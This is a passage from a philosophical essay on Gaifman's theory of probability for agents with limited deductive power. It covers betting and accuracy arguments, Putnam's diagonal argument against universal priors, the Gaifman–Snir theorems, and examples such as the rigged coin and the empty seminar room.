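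To apply this to a pool, we can imagine a bookmaker who has the same sentences and accepted axioms as the agent. In the version over the Boolean closure, the agent's probabilities come from weights on the rows of a truth table. If the agent bets at prices equal to these probabilities, the gains and losses average to zero over the weighted rows. So the agent can't lose in every row, and the bookmaker can't prove from the table that the bets will lose.

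The four basic conditions don't give the same protection. Let α be "7 divides 91" and β be "91 is not prime", and suppose the agent gives α a probability of 1, α → β a probability of 0.99 and β a probability of 0. Condition (III) doesn't apply, because the agent isn't quite certain of α → β. But a bookmaker can offer these three bets:

1. The agent buys a dollar ticket on α for 99 cents.
2. The agent buys a dollar ticket on α → β for 98 cents.
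3. The agent sells a dollar ticket on β for 1 cent.

The agent has spent $1.96. If both tickets they bought win, β is true by modus ponens, and they have to pay out a dollar on the ticket they sold. So they receive at most a dollar net from the three tickets, and they lose at least 96 cents. The bookmaker needs only modus ponens and three sentences from the agent's own pool to work this out.

The following rule would prevent such losses:

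Pr(β) ≥ Pr(α) + Pr(α → β) − 1.

In the example, β would need a probability of at least 0.99. Condition (III) is the special case in which Pr(α → β) = 1. The Boolean closure version already satisfies the general rule, because β is true in every row where α and α → β are both true. Someone who wants to support Gaifman's framework with a betting argument therefore has reason to add the rule to the four conditions, even if they don't want everything the closure requires.

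"Knows no more" is also ambiguous. Suppose a bookmaker has found the proof that the earlier reader of 500 cards is still looking for. In Hacking's sense, he knows something she doesn't, so his winnings don't show that she is incoherent. But Gaifman's conditions require her to be certain of the theorem. A betting argument for this requirement needs a bookmaker who has the same pool but unlimited time to search it, and Hacking would have no reason to accept that standard.

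### Accuracy instead of money

Pettigrew extends Hacking's point from betting arguments to arguments based on how far credences are from the truth. Under these arguments, someone is open to criticism if their credences are accuracy dominated, meaning that some alternative credences would be closer to the truth in every relevant case.

One common measure adds up the squared distances between the credences and the truth values, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Suppose someone gives "t is prime" 0.7 and "t is not prime" 0.5. Changing these to 0.6 and 0.4 improves the score whichever is true:

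| | Score of 0.7 and 0.5 | Score of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| t is prime | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| t is not prime | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Lower scores are better, so the original credences are dominated, and the person can see this without knowing anything about t. This is a reason to accept condition (II) that doesn't depend on anyone paying out on a ticket, so it applies even to claims that nobody will ever settle.

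Whether credences are dominated depends on which cases count. If only arithmetically possible cases count, then 0.7 and 0.3 are dominated too, either by 1 and 0 or by 0 and 1. Pettigrew counts all the worlds the person hasn't ruled out, as he does for bets. If t is prime in some of these and not in others, no alternative is better than 0.7 and 0.3 in all of them. He cites a more general theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues. For a broad family of measures, the undominated credences are exactly the weighted averages of the truth values at the worlds that count.

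MacFie argues that it makes no sense to assess an answer to a single mathematical question, because the best answer is obviously the truth. He would score a method over many questions. For the 1,000 numbered stones, always answering 1/50 gives an average squared error of 0.0196, compared with 0.02 for always answering 0 and 0.25 for always answering 1/2. This supports the credence of 1/50 without requiring an impossible world in which a composite number is prime. But it assesses a policy for the whole collection, and Gaifman wants to assess a person's credence about one number. The truth is the best answer about that number only in the sense that a program printing it would get a perfect score, and the person doesn't know which program that is.

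Pettigrew's argument can apply to a single number, and it requires only that each world make every sentence that has a credence either true or false. The rows of a pool's truth table meet this requirement. The argument doesn't require a sentence for each set of worlds, so a person can have credences in a few sentences without having them in all their combinations. If the rows are the relevant worlds, Predd's theorem leads directly to the version over the Boolean closure, since the undominated probabilities are the weighted averages of the remaining rows.

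But this also assumes that the rows left open by the pool are the right ones to use. The reader of the cards hasn't ruled out every world where the theorem is false, so by Pettigrew's standard her credence of 0.5 is undominated. The theorem is true, however, in every row that her pool leaves open, and there a credence of 1 would be more accurate. The accuracy argument supports Gaifman's conditions for her only if she should already have taken account of everything her pool proves. On Pettigrew's view, she should spend an afternoon searching for the proof only if she expects the result to be worth it.

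## Does limited deduction also limit how agents learn from evidence?

In the third section of his 2004 paper, Gaifman argues that every perspective is local. People always assign probabilities using a limited stock of sentences and hypotheses that leaves out some of what they might later consider, and sometimes they have to replace that stock. A pool is one kind of local perspective, but the examples there are more about which hypotheses people think of than about proofs.

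### Jack and the rigged coin

Jack is watching a coin whose results come from a hidden algorithm, but he takes it for an ordinary coin of unknown bias. Gaifman later retold the example in more detail in *Probability and Statistics*. A long run of tosses passes the usual tests for randomness, and the observer concludes that the chance of heads is between 0.55 and 0.6. Someone then claims that a chip in the coin is producing the results with a particular algorithm. The next 50 tosses all agree with the algorithm, and the observer abruptly accepts the claim.

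Conditionalization cannot produce this switch. Let H be the hypothesis that every toss in an infinite sequence will agree with the algorithm. If Jack is certain that the coin is ordinary and has a bias in that range, he gives no single result a probability above 0.6. He therefore gives n agreements in a row a probability of at most 0.6^n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so Pr(H) = 0. Conditioning on any results leaves Pr(H) at 0, because H and the evidence together can't be more probable than H alone.

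If Jack had started with a credence of one in a billion in H, the 50 agreements would have raised the odds to at least 120 to 1 in its favour. An ordinary coin of this kind would produce them with a probability of at most 0.6^50, or about 1 in 124 billion. Jack differs from someone with a one-in-a-billion credence because he hadn't thought of a chip, not because he is more stubborn.

One could instead treat H as a sentence outside Jack's pool, with no probability until someone mentions it. But Gaifman's rule for enlarging a pool, though it may suit new proofs, doesn't suit new hypotheses. The rule conditions only on what the larger pool proves about the old sentences. Adding H proves nothing about the tosses themselves, so Jack's probabilities for future tosses have to stay the same. Suppose he gave agreement on the next ten tosses a probability of at most 0.6^10, or about 0.006, and the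 larger pool proves that H implies agreement on all ten. Then H can't have a probability above 0.006 either, and Jack would have to reject the claim about the chip even after 50 successes.

### Jill and the prime places

Jill has a sequence of ones and zeros that she thinks is random. Without seeing any new digits, she notices that the ones fall exactly at the prime places (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) and changes her view.

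Suppose the sequence has 100 digits, 25 of them ones. There are about 2.4 × 10^23 ways to place 25 ones among 100 digits. Even if Jill could recognise a billion such patterns, the probability that a random arrangement would match one of them is only about 1 in 240 trillion. Before she noticed the pattern, she would have assigned a probability of about 1/4 to a one at place 101. Now she confidently expects ones at places 101 and 103, and a zero at 102.

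Conditioning on the digits cannot explain the change, because Jill was already certain of all of them. This is an instance of the problem of old evidence, which Garber tried to solve by having people condition on the discovery that a hypothesis implies what they already know. His solution requires Jill to have had a credence in the prime hypothesis beforehand, but she had never considered it.

Limited deduction is at least part of Jill's trouble. It follows from the digits and elementary arithmetic that the first 100 match the primes, so in Levi's terms she was committed to this all along. But nothing she accepted entails that the pattern will continue. The same 100 digits also match infinitely many other rules that disagree about the 101st. Someone who could do any deduction instantly would know that all these rules fit, but would still need a reason to take the primes more seriously than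 the others.

### Why not allow for every hypothesis in advance?

Gaifman thinks that nobody can start with a small credence in every such hypothesis, though doing so would apparently have let Jack and Jill avoid their difficulties. He credits the main argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1963. Putnam showed how to take any prior, meaning the whole set of probabilities a person starts with, and define a pattern that a person with that prior will never learn to expect.

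His construction is easy to follow with Laplace's rule, under which the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The construction makes each new toss heads if this probability is 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise.

| Tosses so far | Probability of heads next | Next toss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | heads |
| heads | 2/3 | tails |
| heads, tails | 1/2 | heads |
| heads, tails, heads | 3/5 | tails |

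The resulting sequence alternates between heads and tails. A child would soon see the pattern, but someone using Laplace's rule would never give the result that actually comes next a probability above 1/2, even after a million tosses.

Laplace's rule also fails on "every toss lands heads". It gives n heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × n/(n + 1), which is 1/(n + 1), so it gives an endless run of heads a probability of 0. After a million heads, a person using the rule would be almost certain of heads on the next toss but would still give the generalization a probability of 0. The rule belongs to a family that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied, in which predictions average the observed frequency with a starting value whose weight never changes. Gaifman points out that every rule in the family has this defect. He concludes that people choosing a prior have to decide which generalizations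 they want to be able to learn.

Even if someone repairs the prior by setting aside some credence for "always alternates" and "always heads", Putnam's construction applies to the repaired prior and produces another pattern that it misses. Reserving 1 per cent for "something I haven't thought of" wouldn't be enough for Jack either. This catch-all doesn't give any particular probability to the 50 agreements, so he can't use them to update it. He would first have to decide how much of the 1 per cent to assign to the chip, and conditionalization doesn't determine that share.

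### The price of an open mind

In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) generalized Putnam's point. Their formal language contains arithmetic and terms for observations, so it can express both "toss 7 lands heads" and "the tosses that land heads are the prime-numbered ones". They call it dogmatic to give probability 0 to a hypothesis that could be true, because no evidence can then raise that probability.

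They compare priors using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks things by how hard they are to define. A sentence's level rises with each alternation between "for all" and "there is". "Every toss lands heads" needs only a "for all", so it is on the first level. "Heads never stops turning up" means that for every toss there is a later one that lands heads, so it is on the second level.

The same scale applies to patterns and priors. A pattern is on the first level if a computer can work out each of its terms. It is on the second if a computer can make guesses about each term that eventually settle on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when the guesses have stopped changing. The level of a prior depends on how hard it is to find the probabilities it gives to finite combinations of observations, such as "toss 7 lands heads and toss 9 lands tails".

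Gaifman and Snir's theorems have these consequences:

- For every prior on a given level, some pattern on the same level has probability 0. In particular, every prior that a computer can calculate misses some pattern that a computer can generate.
- One level higher, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every pattern on the level below.

So a prior that is open to all the patterns of one level must be on a higher level. For hypotheses in general, no level is high enough. If the language has no function symbols for observations, some second-level prior gives positive probability to every "for all" hypothesis that could be true. But every prior on the scale gives probability 0 to one hypothesis with a "for all" followed by a "there is". Roughly, the hypothesis is that toss n lands heads exactly when the nth sentence on a list of sentences is a truth of arithmetic. A definable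 prior that gave this hypothesis positive probability would yield a definition of arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an attempt at a universal prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff considered a weighted average of all the probability functions that a computer can calculate. This average learns every pattern that a computer can generate, but, as Solomonoff noted, no computer can calculate the average itself. Leonid Levin later made precise a related approach that requires slightly less than full computability, and Sterkenburg argues that a generalized version of Putnam's argument also defeats this approach.

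Gaifman and Snir also prove that, under quite general conditions, a person's prior gives probability 1 to the claim that growing evidence will lead them to the truth about any given hypothesis. Jack could be certain of this too, but the sequence he is watching is an exception. The theorem allows such exceptions as long as his prior gives them a total probability of 0.

### Does openness also cost more computing time?

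The arithmetical hierarchy is too coarse to show how much computation a better prior would take in practice. All computable priors are on its first level, whether a prediction takes a second or longer than the age of the universe. Gaifman conjectures that the same trade-off holds for the amount of computation, so that a prior open to more hypotheses takes more computation to use.

The 1982 theorems don't prove this. It is false for some artificial collections of patterns, since Gaifman and Snir construct a single pattern that can also serve as a prior giving itself probability 1. They also ask about natural collections, such as the primitive recursive patterns. A computation is primitive recursive if, roughly, the number of times each loop runs is fixed before the loop begins. They leave open whether a primitive recursive prior could give positive probability to every primitive recursive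 pattern.

A small change to Putnam's construction seems to show that no primitive recursive prior can learn every primitive recursive pattern. The changed construction builds a sequence one toss at a time. At each toss, it estimates the probability that the prior gives to the sequence extended by heads and by tails, and picks the result with the lower estimate. This roughly halves the probability of the sequence at every toss, and if the estimates get steadily more accurate, the probability shrinks to 0. The calculation uses only the prior and loops of known length, so if the prior is primitive recursive, the pattern it fails to learn is primitive recursive too.

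A more practical standard is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a prior that gives low probability to sequences that take a long time to compute. It can predict sequences drawn from any probability function that a computer can estimate in polynomial time, but calculating the prior takes longer than polynomial time. The best upper limit they give is doubly exponential, meaning growth like 2^(2^n). This fits Gaifman's conjecture, but the two limits are so far apart that the time required could be moderate or impractically long.

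None of these results makes it hard to add one more hypothesis. If Jack had thought of a particular algorithm, he could have allowed for it with almost no extra effort. But the theorems rule out allowing for all such algorithms.

### Perfect knowledge of arithmetic does not help

The agents in Gaifman and Snir's theorems are logically omniscient. They give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, including the true primality claims, but each still misses some pattern. Jack's predicament therefore doesn't come from limited deduction, and he would still face it if he had an unlimited ability to prove things. By contrast, some finite addition to the pool is always enough to settle a given primality claim by proof.

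Gaifman and Snir rank priors only by how difficult it is to find the probabilities of combinations of observations. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) consider a ranking that also counts the probabilities of arithmetical sentences. No prior of Gaifman and Snir's kind has a place on this scale, because the arithmetical sentences with probability 1 would be exactly the truths of arithmetic, which are again impossible to define by Tarski's theorem. Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that Gaifman and Snir had essentially stated this result without a proof.

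Their newer results concern a weaker requirement, under which only the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, must have probability 1. Some second-level priors meet this requirement, but no computer can calculate one that does. If a computer could, it could go through all the sentences of arithmetic and accept each sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences above 0. It would produce a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and settles every arithmetical question, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. The logical induction algorithm is compatible with this result because its prices become coherent only in the limit.

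This gives Gaifman's 2004 framework a stronger motivation than human weakness, because no computer, however fast, can implement a reasoner who respects every proof in arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a middle ground between knowing every theorem and ignoring logic, and suggest requiring only that B have probability 1 given A and "if A then B". Gaifman's paper, which they don't cite, already offers something like this. The version over the Boolean closure meets the requirement whenever A and "if A then B" have a positive joint probability, and a computer can handle it if the pool is small. But Mercier and colleagues want one set of probabilities for a language rich enough for science, and Gaifman gives up that aim.

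### The empty seminar room

Gaifman's last example involves no hidden pattern and only the simplest arithmetic. Each of the eight students in a seminar is absent with probability 1/6, independently of the others. The probability that nobody comes is (1/6)^8, or 1 in 1,679,616, which is about the probability of winning a lottery. A teacher with a lottery ticket thinks of winning as something that might happen, but on the way to the seminar doesn't think of an empty room that way.

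Gaifman concludes that what people take to be possible depends on their perspective. Someone thinking about a lottery counts a win as possible, but a teacher planning a class doesn't count an empty room as possible. Belief also depends on perspective. The teacher simply believes that someone will come but may hesitate to believe that the ticket will lose. This is awkward for the view that believing something means having a credence above a threshold, because the two credences are almost equal.

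Correcting the unrealistic assumption of independence makes the contrast sharper. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a transport strike will keep everyone at home, the empty room is more than 1,600 times as likely as the lottery win, but most teachers still wouldn't consider the possibility of an empty room.

A better objection is that the stakes explain the difference. A win could be worth a million dollars, whereas an empty room would only waste the teacher's journey. If someone promised the teacher a million dollars if nobody turned up, an empty room would probably start to feel possible, although its probability would not have changed. This is consistent with Gaifman's conclusion, but it suggests that people's interests help determine which perspective they adopt.

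The four conditions on a pool can't explain why the teacher will still prepare the class after calculating the probability that the room will be empty, but will go on hoping to win the lottery. Leaving "the room will be empty" out of the pool would give it no probability, which isn't the same as treating it as impossible. Once the teacher has done the multiplication, the sentence is in the pool with a probability of 1 in 1,679,616, like "my ticket will win", and the conditions don't treat the two differently.
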